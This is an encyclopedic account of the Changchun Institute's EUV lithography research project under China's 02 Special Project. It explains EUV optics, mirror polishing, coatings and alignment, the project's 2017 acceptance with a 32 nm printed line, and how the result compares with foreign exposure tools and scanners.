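# The Changchun Institute's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Project under China's 02 Special Project

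## EUV lithography and China's first experiments, to 2008

"Research on key technologies of extreme ultraviolet lithography" (极紫外光刻关键技术研究) was a Chinese state research project that ran from 2008 to 2017, led by the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP), part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It dealt with the optics of EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm wavelength. CIOMP's team made a two-mirror projection objective, built a small exposure apparatus around it and printed lines 32 nm wide in photoresist. Shen (2017), in *"Research on Key Technologies of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography" Passed Acceptance*, a report in the newspaper China Science News, described the result as a first for China. State-appointed experts accepted the project's results in 2017. The apparatus printed small, stationary test patterns and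 was still far from a machine that can make chips.

### How a lithography machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine works roughly like a slide projector that shrinks the image. An illumination system shapes the light from a source and spreads it evenly over a mask, the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. A projection objective then forms a reduced image of the mask on a silicon wafer. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a thin film whose chemistry changes where light strikes it. A developer washes away either the exposed or the unexposed parts, depending on the type of resist, and etching transfers the pattern into the material below. Production machines, called scanners, move the mask and wafer in step during each exposure, then shift the wafer to expose the next patch.

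At 13.5 nm every one of these parts has to change, because nearly everything absorbs the light. Air absorbs it, so the whole optical path has to be in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, and even a transparent lens would be of little use, because at wavelengths below about 30 nm the refractive index of every material is close to 1, so light barely bends when it passes from vacuum into a solid. EUV systems therefore use mirrors. An ordinary mirror facing the beam reflects very little EUV light, so opticians either let the light skim the surface at a very shallow angle (grazing incidence), where plain metal reflects well, or coat the mirror with dozens of alternating thin layers, usually molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that the weak reflections from all the layers add up.

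Even the layered mirrors lose much of the light. *极紫外投影光刻原理装置的集成研究* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2002), the paper on CIOMP's first EUV device, gives a reflectivity of a little over 66% for a molybdenum–silicon coating at 13 nm. At that reflectivity, two mirrors in a row pass on about 44% of the light, and the six mirrors of a production objective about 8%. In a modern scanner the mask must also be a mirror, and the illumination system adds several more, so the source has to be very bright.

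Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Global technical cooperation from the perspective of extreme ultraviolet lithography development*, describe how the Dutch company ASML, in their account the world's only maker of EUV scanners, produces EUV light. A powerful pulsed carbon dioxide laser hits droplets of tin and turns them into plasma, which radiates in all directions. A collector mirror gathers some of that radiation and sends it to the illumination system. The plasma also throws off debris that can foul the mirrors, a problem CIOMP's far smaller device shared.

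### Resolution, and some terms that are easy to mix up

The reason for putting up with all this is a short formula. Li, Nan and colleagues (2023), in *极紫外光刻机曝光系统光学设计研究与进展*, a review of EUV optical design, give it as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the "critical dimension", is the smallest feature the machine can print acceptably. λ is the wavelength. NA is the numerical aperture of the objective on the wafer side, which measures how wide a cone of light converges on each point of the image. A wider cone resolves finer detail. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can adjust, such as the illumination angles, mask design and resist process. It has no unit, and a smaller value is better.

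Li and colleagues list an NA of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nm for ASML's NXE:3400C EUV scanner. With k1 at 0.32, the formula gives 0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 13 nm. The best scanners of the previous generation use 193 nm light and reach an NA of 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The same k1 then gives 0.32 × 193 / 1.35, or about 46 nm. EUV light can therefore print features less than a third the size in a single exposure, despite a much narrower cone.

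The formula assumes an objective that is close to perfect. Wavefront error is the distance by which the light leaving the objective departs from its ideal shape, usually given as a root mean square (RMS) in nanometres. Jin and colleagues used a common rule of thumb that an objective needs an RMS wavefront error below one fourteenth of the wavelength to perform near its theoretical limit. That allows almost 14 nm for 193 nm light but only 0.93 nm for 13 nm light, and the errors of all the mirrors together have to fit within that limit. Shortening the wavelength tightens the demands on the optics in the same proportion as it improves the resolution, which is a large part of why EUV took so long to develop.

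In chipmaking, line width is the width of one printed line, and pitch is that width plus the space beside it, so 32 nm lines with equal gaps have a pitch of 64 nm. A technology node ("7 nm", "3 nm") is the industry's label for a generation of chip process, and it long ago stopped matching any particular width. Zeng and colleagues note that scanners with a resolution of 13 nm make chips for the "3 nm" node. Printing a 32 nm line therefore does not show that a laboratory can make chips at the 32 nm node, which also requires aligning many layers, with few defects, over whole wafers.

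### CIOMP and the device of 2002

CIOMP is in Changchun, in the north-eastern province of Jilin, and houses the State Key Laboratory of Applied Optics. According to Shen, its researchers took up EUV and X-ray imaging in the 1990s and concentrated on light sources, very smooth polishing and multilayer coatings. Lithography was only one of the uses they had in mind. *Soft X-ray and extreme ultraviolet optics in CIOMP* (Chen, Ni and Wang, 2007) reviews the institute's work and gives prominence to space science, including an EUV telescope for observing the sun. It also lists a plasma source with a liquid target, a photon-counting detector and an instrument for measuring mirror reflectivity at wavelengths from 5 to 50 nm. With that equipment, the institute could make and test most of the parts of a simple EUV printer itself.

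It had begun to do so some years earlier. *Development of elementary arrangement for soft X-ray projection lithography* (Jin, Wang and Cao, 2000) presented a design meant to resolve better than 0.2 μm. "Soft X-ray" was then a common name for this part of the spectrum. Jin Chunshui's team had tightened the target by the time it described the assembled device. The English abstract of *Development of Elementary Arrangement for Exterme Ultraviolet Projection Lithography* (2002) gives a design resolution better than 0.1 μm over an image field 0.1 mm in diameter. Chinese accounts usually date the device to 2002, when the paper was published, although the journal received the manuscript in June 2001.

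The device's laser fired ten one-joule pulses a second, each lasting about 10 nanoseconds, at a copper target, creating a plasma that emitted light at 13 nm. Each pulse dug a pit in the copper, so the target rotated to expose a fresh surface. A grazing-incidence condenser, a hollow ellipsoidal mirror coated with a nickel alloy, collected the light and directed it through a transmission mask. Modern scanners reflect light off the mask instead. Transmission is simpler for a small experiment, but solids absorb so much EUV light that the clear parts of the mask have to be extremely thin or open. The objective then projected the pattern, reduced tenfold, onto a silicon wafer coated with PMMA, a standard experimental resist.

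The image stayed sharp over a depth of less than 1 μm, which made focusing difficult. The team focused by moving the mask instead of the wafer. Because the system shrank the image tenfold, moving the mask along the optical axis shifted the image only a hundredth as far, so a stage with 1 μm steps could set the focus to about 10 nm.

For the objective, Jin and colleagues chose a Schwarzschild design, which uses two spherical mirrors, one convex and one concave, with a common centre of curvature. With the right ratio between the two radii, the main image errors of spherical mirrors cancel. Smaller errors remain, and they limit both the NA and the size of the usable field. The team said it accepted those limits because CIOMP could not yet make aspheric mirrors, whose curvature departs from a sphere, accurate to a small fraction of a nanometre. Printing below 0.1 μm over a field more than a millimetre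 wide would have required such mirrors.

The spherical mirrors also weren't good enough. In a test with red laser light of 632.8 nm, the assembled objective had a wavefront error of 0.028 wavelengths, or about 18 nm. If that is an RMS value, it is about 19 times the 0.93 nm limit that the team's own rule gives for 13 nm light. Jin and colleagues concluded that the device could not reach its design resolution. The alignment had gone about as well as their simulation predicted, and they attributed the problem to ring-shaped errors on the mirror surfaces. These errors remained because their interferometer, the instrument that maps the shape of a mirror, was not precise enough to show the polishers what still needed correcting. They hoped to solve this with a more precise type they were developing, the point-diffraction interferometer.

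The 2002 paper reports no printed pattern. The figure usually given for the device comes from Li and colleagues, who write that it printed features of 0.75 μm, more than seven times coarser than the design. This is modest for such a short wavelength, since steppers of 1980 already managed 1.25 μm with a mercury lamp at 436 nm, according to Li's book on the optics of lithography machines, *先进光刻机曝光系统光学设计*. The Changchun device did show that one Chinese institute could put a plasma source, a condenser, multilayer mirrors and a vacuum system together and get an EUV image in resist. In a later talk, *EUVL Activities in China*, Li (2013) showed a finer resist pattern, of 250 nm, from a two-mirror CIOMP system with an NA of 0.1, citing a 2007 conference paper. It is unclear whether this was the 2002 device with better mirrors or a new one, though the light source and the number of mirrors match.

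Other countries had a long lead. Researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT reported the first EUV exposures in 1986. Tichenor, Kubiak and colleagues used the same basic layout as CIOMP, with a gold target instead of copper, ten years before the Changchun paper. They described it in *High-resolution soft-x-ray projection imaging…* (1992), a paper for the Optical Society of America's annual meeting. By 2001 a group of American national laboratories had a four-mirror research machine, the Engineering Test Stand, which printed 100 nm features and had an exposure field 26 mm wide. ASML followed in 2006 with a six-mirror test scanner, installing one in Belgium and another in Albany, New York.

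### The 02 Special Project

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, had paid for the 2002 device, but the money for the next stage came from a different kind of programme. In February 2006 China's State Council published *The National Medium- and Long-Term Program for Science and Technology Development (2006-2020)*. Its targets for 2020, as summarised in Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006), were to spend more than 2.5% of GDP on research and development and to cut China's reliance on foreign technology to 30% or less.

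Besides a long list of priority topics, the plan provided for a small number of "major special projects". Each was to concentrate on a strategic product, a widely needed technology or a large engineering project, in the hope that a major advance in one field would help others progress. The second on the list covered manufacturing equipment and complete processes for very-large-scale integrated circuits, hence the name 02 Special Project. It was meant to give China its own chipmaking tools and processes.

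The 02 Special Project was a programme that paid for many separate projects. One example is its EUV photoresist project. According to the Institute of Chemistry, Chinese Academy of Sciences' *化学所承担的国家科技重大专项(02专项)极紫外光刻胶项目顺利通过国家验收* (2018), two academy institutes and a Beijing company carried out the work jointly, and a task document set the targets for materials and equipment in advance. The project ended with acceptance (验收), a formal review in which one group of experts checked the technical results, using a report from on-site tests, and another checked how the team had spent the money. A pass therefore means that a team delivered what its task document required. A notice of acceptance seldom gives enough detail to judge how ambitious those requirements were.

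In lithography, the programme's nearer goal was a scanner using 193 nm light for the 90 nm node, and Li's book records that a Chinese prototype of that machine printed patterns in resist. EUV was a more distant and less certain goal. When the programme took it up in 2008, it placed EUV under "forward-looking research" on equipment for the 32–22 nm nodes. That was reasonable at the time. Two years later, no chipmaker was yet using EUV in production, and *Optical system of extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Wang, 2010) still described it as a candidate for the 32–16 nm nodes. The wording of the heading also suggests that the planners were paying for know-how and leaving a working scanner to a later project. CIOMP led the EUV work, with six other institutes and universities as partners.

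## Partners and technical work, 2008 to 2016

Jin Chunshui, whose team had built the 2002 device, led the new project at CIOMP. Zeng and colleagues name six partners. Three were institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences: the Institute of Optics and Electronics in Chengdu, the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, and the Institute of Microelectronics in Beijing. The others were Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, and Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

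No company is on that list. In the American consortium behind the Engineering Test Stand, Intel, IBM, AMD and other chipmakers worked with three national laboratories. Zeng and colleagues conclude that EUV development in China, as elsewhere, involved close cooperation between research teams and industry, but their list of Chinese partners doesn't support the claim about industry. Cooperation with industry matters because the size of a printed line depends on the source, mask, objective, stages, resist and process together, so a toolmaker has to keep exchanging information with its suppliers and with the factories that use its machines. Such exchange mattered less for a project limited to "key technologies".

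Shen's newspaper report gives the best idea of what those technologies were. It lists the making and testing of very accurate aspheric mirrors, multilayer coatings, and the assembly and testing of the objective, all of which concern the optics. A production scanner would also have needed a powerful light source and fast, precise stages that work in a vacuum, but Shen describes no work on either during the project.

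Neither CIOMP nor the programme office appears to have published the budget or the contract's numerical targets. The closest figure to a target is the wavefront error Shen gives for the finished objective, "better than 0.75 nm RMS". The wording sounds like a contract limit that the team met, but this is a guess.

It is also hard to tell what each partner did. Beijing Institute of Technology worked on ways of measuring EUV objectives. A review written there, *At-Wavelength Interferometry of Projection Optics for Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (Liu and Li, 2009), acknowledges a national major-project grant numbered 2008ZX02501009. The number contains both the year the project began and what looks like the programme's "02", so CIOMP's project is a likely source of the money, but the paper does not name it. The Institute of Microelectronics made an EUV mask, apparently with other funds. Harbin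 Institute of Technology had studied EUV light sources and imaging since the 1990s, which may explain why it joined but does not show what it contributed. Public accounts of the project name the remaining three partners without describing their tasks.

### How accurate the mirrors had to be

An error in a mirror's surface counts twice. Where the surface is 1 nm too low, light travels 1 nm further on the way in and another 1 nm on the way out, so the wavefront is off by 2 nm. Errors on separate mirrors are normally unrelated, and unrelated errors add as squares. If each of N mirrors has an RMS surface error s, the wavefront error W is

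W = 2s × √N

With two mirrors and a wavefront error of 0.75 nm, s is 0.75 / 2.83, or about 0.27 nm, slightly more than the distance of about 0.24 nm between neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal. An RMS value can be this small because it averages over the whole surface.

Even 0.27 nm is too generous, because it leaves no allowance for errors from the coatings or from slightly misplaced mirrors. If those errors together add 0.4 nm, the mirror surfaces can contribute at most √(0.75² − 0.4²), or 0.63 nm, which allows a shape error of 0.22 nm on each mirror. These allowances are calculated, because Shen gives a wavefront error for the whole objective but no shape error for either mirror.

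More mirrors make the problem much harder. Liu and Li put the limit for a production objective below the 32 nm node at 0.45 nm. If six mirrors shared that limit equally, each one's share would be 0.09 nm, a third of the two-mirror allowance.

Each extra mirror also reduces the light that gets through. At 70% reflectivity, slightly better than the best coatings of the time, two mirrors pass 49% of the light and six pass about 12%. A two-mirror objective at that reflectivity passes about a tenth more light than one with CIOMP's 66% coatings of 2002, and a six-mirror objective passes more than two fifths more.

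This makes two mirrors a sensible choice for a first precise objective, although the image field is small. CIOMP's project did not go beyond two mirrors, but Chinese designers were already considering more. In 2010, Wang discussed a six-mirror aspheric objective for the 22 nm node in a review that acknowledged support from a national major project.

### Polishing

Aspheric mirrors, which had been beyond CIOMP's ability in 2002, are harder to polish than spherical ones. A large rigid tool fits a sphere in any position because the curvature is the same everywhere, but it does not fit an asphere, whose curvature changes from the centre to the edge. Opticians instead use a small tool or an ion beam and keep it longer over areas where more material must be removed. Small tools, however, tend to leave ripples.

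Those ripples matter because the surface has to be right at every scale. Broad errors, comparable with the width of the mirror, distort the image. Ripples around a millimetre across throw light a short way from where it belongs and fill the dark parts of the pattern with haze. Finer roughness scatters light out of the image altogether. For a surface with an RMS roughness σ, a standard estimate of the fraction lost is

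1 − exp[−(4πσ/λ)²]

A mirror with a surface roughness of 0.2 nm loses about 3.4% of the light at 13.5 nm. It would lose less than 0.002% of the red laser light CIOMP used to test its first objective, so a mirror that looks flawless in visible light can still be too rough for EUV.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2021) write in *Research progress of elastic emission machining in optical manufacturing* that fields such as EUV lithography require atomic-level roughness and shape errors below a nanometre at all scales, in some cases only a few dozen picometres (thousandths of a nanometre). In the method they review, a spinning wheel or ball that doesn't touch the mirror drives a stream of liquid carrying very fine particles past it. The particles bond with the outermost atoms and carry some of them away, with very little damage to the material underneath.

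Jin's team took an interest in this method. A Chinese patent document published in May 2016, late in the project, names Wang Jun, Jin Chunshui and Wang Liping as the inventors of a tool wheel for elastic emission machining. The tool fits the project's needs well, but the document doesn't prove that the team finished the objective's mirrors this way. The 2021 review still listed polishing complex surfaces to atomic smoothness among the field's unsolved problems.

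Polishers also need to measure where the surface is wrong, and measurement had been the weak point in 2002. An ordinary interferometer compares the mirror with a polished reference surface, which has errors of its own. A point-diffraction interferometer avoids this problem by passing light through a tiny pinhole. The light spreads out as an almost perfect sphere, which serves as the reference. An aspheric mirror departs from this sphere by design, so the operator has to separate the intended departure from the surface errors.

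### Coating the mirrors

The next step is the multilayer. The reflections from its molybdenum–silicon pairs reinforce one another only if each pair delays the light by one whole wavelength more than the pair above. For light arriving at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the thickness Λ of one pair must roughly satisfy

2Λ × cos θ = λ

This makes a pair about half a wavelength thick, or close to 7 nm. Refraction inside the layers raises the value slightly.

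The required thickness depends on the angle, which differs from mirror to mirror. In *Wavefront aberrations induced by coatings in high-precision imaging systems*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues at CIOMP (2026) give the example of their six-mirror design, which has an NA of 0.25 and 40 layer pairs on each mirror. The average angle ranges from 3.7° on one mirror to 17.6° on another, and the matching pair thickness from 7.01 to 7.34 nm. The coating machine has to reproduce this difference of a third of a nanometre in all 40 pairs.

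The coating also changes the shape of the wavefront. Light reflects from many depths within the stack, so the phase of the combined reflection varies with the angle of incidence, and the light leaves the mirror slightly to one side of where it arrived. In the 2026 calculation, coatings of uniform thickness raised the RMS wavefront error from 0.016 to 0.842 wavelengths, or from 0.2 nm to 11 nm, far above the limit of 0.45 nm. Most of this error was tilt, which shifts and stretches the image more than it blurs it, and designers can allow for much of the change if they include the coating from the start.

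Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis by Wang Jun, which is closer to the Changchun project because it deals with a two-mirror Schwarzschild objective. Uniform coatings made the image much worse, and changing either the mask distance or the image distance alone could not correct it. Graded coatings, whose thickness varies across the mirror, also degraded the image somewhat, but refocusing restored it almost to its theoretical limit. A coating machine for an EUV objective therefore needs to vary the layers deliberately across a curved surface as well as repeat them exactly.

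*Integrated Development of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Mask at 32 nm Node* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2013) cites some of the Jin group's work on coatings. In 2011 Yu Bo, Li Chun and Jin published a way to measure how quickly molybdenum and silicon diffuse into each other, by reflecting X-rays off the stack of layers at a shallow angle. This diffusion blurs the boundaries between the layers and lowers the reflectivity. In 2012 Zhu Wenxiu, Jin and others described a coating that improves spectral purity, which matters because a plasma source also emits light outside the wanted band, and some of that light can expose the resist.

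Once coated, the mirrors have to stay clean, because EUV light breaks up stray hydrocarbon molecules on the surface and leaves a film of carbon that absorbs light. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2014), in *Techniques of radiation contamination monitoring for extreme ultraviolet devices*, compared ways of detecting such films while the mirrors remain inside the machine. They favoured an ellipsometer linked by optical fibre, which measures how reflection changes the polarisation of light and is very sensitive to thin films. They name the 02 Special Project in their funding note, which is the clearest documentary link between a technical paper from Jin's group and the programme. The paper is a review, so it shows what problems the group was preparing for but gives no results from a finished instrument.

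### Measuring and aligning the objective

Even if both mirrors are good, a two-mirror objective performs poorly when their spacing, tilt or centring is wrong. To align the mirrors, engineers measure the wavefront, work out which mirror movement would correct the error, make that movement, and measure again. Visible light is enough for the early rounds. The last rounds need the working EUV wavelength, because visible light interacts differently with the mirrors' multilayer coating. Liu and Li make this point and estimate that the measuring instrument must be accurate to 0.1 nm.

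The most accurate instrument in their comparison was the phase-shifting point-diffraction interferometer. It works in five steps:

1. A pinhole on the mask side of the objective cleans up the incoming beam.
2. A grating splits the beam in two.
3. Both beams pass through the objective and pick up its errors. At the image, one of them goes through a second, much smaller pinhole, which removes those errors and turns the beam into a nearly perfect sphere. The other goes through an open window and keeps them.
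4. The two beams overlap on a camera and form stripes.
5. Moving the grating sideways shifts the stripes. From several such pictures a computer calculates the wavefront.

The method reached an accuracy of 0.04 to 0.08 nm, but measuring a full field took about 42 minutes. It also fails on a badly aligned objective, because if the wavefront error exceeds roughly 1 nm, the focused spot becomes so large that little light gets through the pinhole and the stripes fade. For an NA of 0.25 or more, the pinhole must be less than 50 nm wide, in a metal film about 150 nm thick.

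Shearing interferometers tolerate larger errors. They compare the wavefront with a copy of itself shifted slightly to one side, so they need no pinhole at the image. The best one in the comparison was accurate to 0.15 nm, could handle errors up to about 14 nm and took 17 minutes. In the sequence Liu and Li describe, the operator begins with a simple knife-edge test, brings the error below 1 nm with the shearing instrument and finishes with the pinhole instrument.

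Other countries had years of practice with these tools. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California started building one in 1993, and by 2009 had used it to measure and align nine EUV objectives, reaching wavefront errors between 0.55 and 0.69 nm. Japanese researchers had compared seven methods on a single apparatus. The review contains no measurement of a Chinese objective. Shen does not describe how CIOMP measured its own, or at what wavelength, so there is too little detail to judge the 0.75 nm figure.

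### The mask of 2013

Du Yuchan and others at the Institute of Microelectronics, together with Li Chun of CIOMP, made what they describe as China's first EUV mask in the standard 6-inch format. It was a mirror with an absorbing pattern on top, unlike the transmission mask of 2002.

The mask's base was a polished plate of Zerodur, a glass ceramic that barely expands when heated. It carried 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, then 20 nm of silicon dioxide as a protective buffer, then a layer of chromium to absorb the light. The team simulated chromium layers of 50, 70 and 90 nm. At 50 nm, areas meant to be dark reflected too much light, but 70 and 90 nm both worked. The team chose 70 nm because light strikes the mask at an angle and a taller absorber casts a longer shadow, which shifts the printed line and changes its width.

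An electron beam drew the pattern in a resist on top of the chromium. Electrons scatter in the material and expose resist beside the intended line, so Du and colleagues simulated the paths of 20,000 electrons at 50 and 100 kV. The higher voltage cut the scattering coefficient from 0.048 to 0.008, so they used 100 kV. A plasma then etched the pattern into the chromium. It removed chromium more than 200 times as fast as the silicon dioxide buffer, so the etching could stop there without harming the mirror below.

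The finished mask had features smaller than 100 nm, and their size was controlled to better than 20 nm. Production EUV scanners shrink the pattern fourfold, so 100 nm on the mask would become 25 nm on the wafer, and a 20 nm error would become 5 nm, about a sixth of a 32 nm line. Chipmakers commonly aim to keep variation from all causes within about a tenth of the line width, so the mask was accurate enough for experiments but not for production.

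The paper concludes that the process is suitable for production and that the mask has few defects, but it reports no defect count, no measured EUV reflectivity and no exposure made with the mask. The best foreign mask blanks at the time had 0.04 defects larger than 50 nm per square centimetre, or about three over a pattern area of this size. The polished plate's reported roughness of 0.9 nm also looks high. If that is an RMS value and the coating had the same roughness, the mask would scatter about half the light. But an atomic force microscope measured only 0.1 nm on the chromium on top, so the two numbers may describe roughness at different scales.

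Du and colleagues acknowledge two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and do not mention the 02 Special Project. Formally, then, this was not a product of CIOMP's project, although a partner institute made it during the project years with a CIOMP co-author. CIOMP may have supplied the coating, given Li Chun's earlier research on molybdenum–silicon stacks, but the paper does not confirm this. Du and colleagues also credit CIOMP with printing lines 150 nm wide in 2003, much finer than the 0.75 μm that Li Yanqiu's group later gave for the 2002 device.

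### A separate project for photoresist

The 02 Special Project's photoresist work, "Research on EUV photoresist materials and laboratory testing technology" (极紫外光刻胶材料与实验室检测技术研究), was separate from CIOMP's project. The Institute of Chemistry led the photoresist work with the academy's Technical Institute of Physics and Chemistry and the company Beijing Kehua Microelectronics Materials as partners. None of these organizations was among CIOMP's six partners.

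The team designed and synthesised the main ingredients, mixed them into resists and built laboratory equipment for a first assessment of the resists' performance. It applied for 15 patents, five of them international, and had received ten by the time its project passed acceptance on 24 May 2018, about ten months after Shen reported the acceptance of CIOMP's project. The institute's notice does not mention CIOMP's exposure apparatus or any test of the new resists on it.

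## The 32 nm exposure and the acceptance of 2017

According to a notice that Li and colleagues cite, CIOMP announced on 30 November 2016 that the project had completed its on-site tests, the last step before acceptance. The acceptance meeting took place at the institute in June 2017, probably on the 21st. Zeng and colleagues give that date for CIOMP's notice of the acceptance, although the notice's web address suggests it went online on 4 July. Shen's newspaper report followed on 10 July.

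The 32 nm pattern probably predates the acceptance. Li and colleagues date the pattern to 2017, but their source for it is the November 2016 notice. Shen also mentions eight years of work, which would end in 2016 if counted from 2008.

Shen lists a two-mirror objective with a wavefront error better than 0.75 nm RMS, an exposure apparatus, and China's first resist pattern with 32 nm lines made by EUV projection lithography. Li and colleagues add that the apparatus was static and had a small field. In a static exposure, the mask and wafer stay still while the objective prints one small patch.

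Both accounts describe the pattern only by its line width. It may have been a dense row of lines with equal gaps, or a few isolated lines, which are easier to print. In a resist that dissolves where light has struck it, a longer exposure narrows a line from both sides, so an isolated line can be thinner than any the objective could print in a dense row. Li and colleagues mention a Japanese experiment that produced isolated lines of 40 nm but dense lines no narrower than 60 nm.

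### The missing specifications

Neither account gives the NA, field size, light source, mask, resist or exposure dose, but a 2015 talk offers a good clue to the NA and field size. The talk, also titled *EUVL Activities in China*, was a survey of Chinese work by Wang Xiangzhao of the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, one of the project's partners. One slide, based on a 2014 journal paper, describes a CIOMP imaging system with an NA of 0.25, a field of 0.5 × 0.3 mm, fivefold reduction and a wavefront error of 0.23 nm RMS.

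The slide does not name the project, but the institute, the date and the small field are all consistent with it. The 0.23 nm is probably a design value that excludes errors from making and aligning the mirrors. Since independent errors add as squares, a total of 0.75 nm would leave about 0.71 nm for manufacture and alignment.

The light source is harder to guess. According to Wang Xiangzhao's slides, the Shanghai institute had produced 13.5 nm light by firing a laser at tin droplets and was aiming for 10 W. Huazhong University also worked on tin droplets, and Harbin Institute of Technology worked on electrical discharges in xenon. All three were among the project's six partners, though the project may not have paid for this work. CIOMP could have used one of their sources, or a laser plasma source of its own, as in 2002.

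The slides also show a 32 nm pattern that is easy to mistake for CIOMP's. It comes from a 2014 paper and was made in a resist from the Institute of Chemistry, with a line-width roughness below 2.5 nm. The slide does not name the exposure tool. If CIOMP's pattern was the first made in China by EUV projection, the chemists must have exposed theirs abroad or by a method that needs no projection objective.

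### What the two numbers imply

The Strehl ratio is a convenient way to judge a wavefront error. It compares the peak brightness in the image of a single point with the peak a perfect objective would give. For small errors it is roughly

S = exp[−(2πW/λ)²]

where W is the RMS wavefront error. An error of 0.75 nm is one eighteenth of the 13.5 nm wavelength, which gives a Strehl ratio of about 0.89. The usual limit for near-perfect imaging, one fourteenth of the wavelength, is 0.96 nm and corresponds to about 0.82. The objective was inside that limit, and its error was some 24 times smaller than the 18 nm Jin's team had measured on the objective of 2002.

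Chipmaking requires smaller aberrations than this rule allows. Goldberg, Naulleau and colleagues warn in *EUV interferometric testing and alignment of the 0.3 NA MET optic* (2004) that aberrations of a few tenths of a nanometre can noticeably shrink the process window, the range of focus and dose within which a pattern still prints correctly.

The line width gives a rough idea of the NA. With k1 at 0.61, the classic value for telling two neighbouring points apart, the resolution formula gives

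NA = 0.61 × 13.5 / 32 ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the NA of 0.25 in Wang Xiangzhao's slides, which would give 33 nm. So 32 nm is about what such an objective should print without special illumination. The calculation does not prove the NA, however, because k1 can in principle go as low as 0.25 for lines with equal gaps, and an NA of about 0.11 would then be enough. Isolated lines have no such firm limit.

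### An American tool with the same line width

The closest foreign equivalent is the Micro Exposure Tool (MET), which two American national laboratories and the German optics company Zeiss completed in 2004. It also had two aspheric mirrors and made static exposures. Its NA was 0.3 and its field was 200 × 600 μm, and Li and colleagues give its resolution as 32 nm. CIOMP reached the same resolution about twelve years later.

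The MET team had more help. Zeiss made the mirrors, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory coated and assembled them, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory aligned them using EUV light from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very bright beams. Even so, the team had trouble determining how good the objective was.

The wavefront error predicted from measurements of the individual mirrors was 0.17 nm. Livermore then remeasured the convex mirror and found a shape error that alone could add 0.44 nm. After alignment in visible light, the error of the whole objective was 0.56 nm. At Berkeley, the first comparable measurement with EUV light gave 1.19 nm. Most of the increase was spherical aberration, in which light from the edge of a mirror focuses at a different distance from light near the centre. Goldberg and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from a difference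 between the instruments or from the mirrors moving during the journey.

Realignment reduced the error at the centre of the field to 0.55 nm. In the hours after an adjustment, the alignment sometimes jumped by 0.2 or 0.3 nm, and in one case letting gas into the vacuum chamber seems to have caused this.

Li and colleagues give 0.4 nm for the MET without explaining how the figure was obtained. The 0.55 nm figure was measured on one MET objective, at one point in its field, and covers 37 aberration terms. The lower figure may describe another copy of the objective, a different selection of aberrations or a design goal.

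The same questions apply to CIOMP's 0.75 nm, because Shen does not state the measuring wavelength, the position in the field or the aberrations included. Wang Xiangzhao's institute had a point-diffraction interferometer that used 532 nm green light and gave results repeatable to about 0.05 nm. CIOMP may have relied on it or on something similar. Repeatable results can still be wrong, and if the error at the EUV wavelength were a few tenths of a nanometre larger than 0.75 nm, the objective would be outside the 0.96 nm limit. The printed lines are better evidence that the optics worked, because printing them required the mirrors, coatings and alignment to work together in EUV light.

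### Scanners abroad

Small exposure tools like the MET were for studying resists and masks before full-size machines existed. CIOMP had one only a decade after the first full-size machines. ASML's test scanner of 2006 had an NA of 0.25, probably the same as CIOMP's objective, but printed a field of 26 × 33 mm, about 5,700 times the area of the field in Wang Xiangzhao's slides. Nikon built a comparable machine in Japan a year later.

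| Tool | Year | Mirrors in objective | NA | Reported resolution | Wavefront error, RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Exposure Tool | 2004 | 2 | 0.30 | 32 nm | 0.55 nm (Goldberg and colleagues) or 0.4 nm (Li and colleagues) |
| ASML test scanner | 2006 | 6 | 0.25 | patterns for the 32 nm node | not given |
| Nikon EUV1 | 2007 | 6 | 0.25 | 30 nm | not given |
| ASML NXE:3100 | 2011 | 6 | 0.25 | 27 nm | under 0.8 nm |
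| CIOMP apparatus | 2016 | 2 | probably 0.25 | 32 nm line width | under 0.75 nm |
| ASML NXE:3400B | 2017 | 6 | 0.33 | 13 nm | under 0.2 nm |

The wavefront limit for the NXE:3100, a pre-production scanner, was no tighter than CIOMP's, but it was harder to meet. The objective had six mirrors, which allowed each surface an error of about 0.16 nm, compared with 0.27 nm for two mirrors, and it had to perform across a field 26 mm wide. ASML tightened the limit with each of its next three models, down to 0.2 nm for the NXE:3400B, which corresponds to a Strehl ratio of 0.99.

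### Why a 32 nm line is not a 32 nm process

Zeng and colleagues name four measures of a lithography tool: control of line width, overlay (how well each layer lines up with those below), focus and throughput, none of which depends on a single component alone. They contrast this with an observation satellite, where one team can build the rocket and another the camera, with little need to adjust to each other. A scanner's parts have to be tuned together, and a laboratory that has mastered the objective still has most of that tuning to do.

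The small field alone rules out production. Covering a 300 mm wafer with patches of 0.5 × 0.3 mm would take about 470,000 exposures, or five and a half days per layer at one exposure a second, and an advanced chip has dozens of layers. The patches would also have to join without visible seams.

Overlay, the alignment of one layer with another, is a separate problem. Layers have to line up to within a few nanometres, and a test pattern in a single layer of resist does not test this alignment. Neither Shen nor Li and colleagues report an overlay test.

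Focus is easier to hold in a static exposure than in a scanner. At an NA of 0.25, the image stays sharp over a depth of only about 200 nm. A laboratory can adjust the focus for one patch and try again if it misses, but a scanner must stay within that depth as the wafer moves, across a field about fifty times as wide. Defects also matter more in production. A few good lines under a microscope show that the process can work, but a factory needs billions of features with almost no failures.

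The difference in light is just as large. At a typical resist dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, exposing a 0.5 × 0.3 mm patch takes 30 microjoules at the wafer, while a full scanner field takes about 0.17 joules. A production tool loses most of its light in its mirrors and still has to expose thousands of fields an hour. The ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* reports that an ASML executive said the company had demonstrated a steady 250 W from its source. By some estimates, the industry had spent more than $20 billion developing EUV. The Shanghai institute's goal of 10 W would have been enough for experiments but not for a fast scanner.

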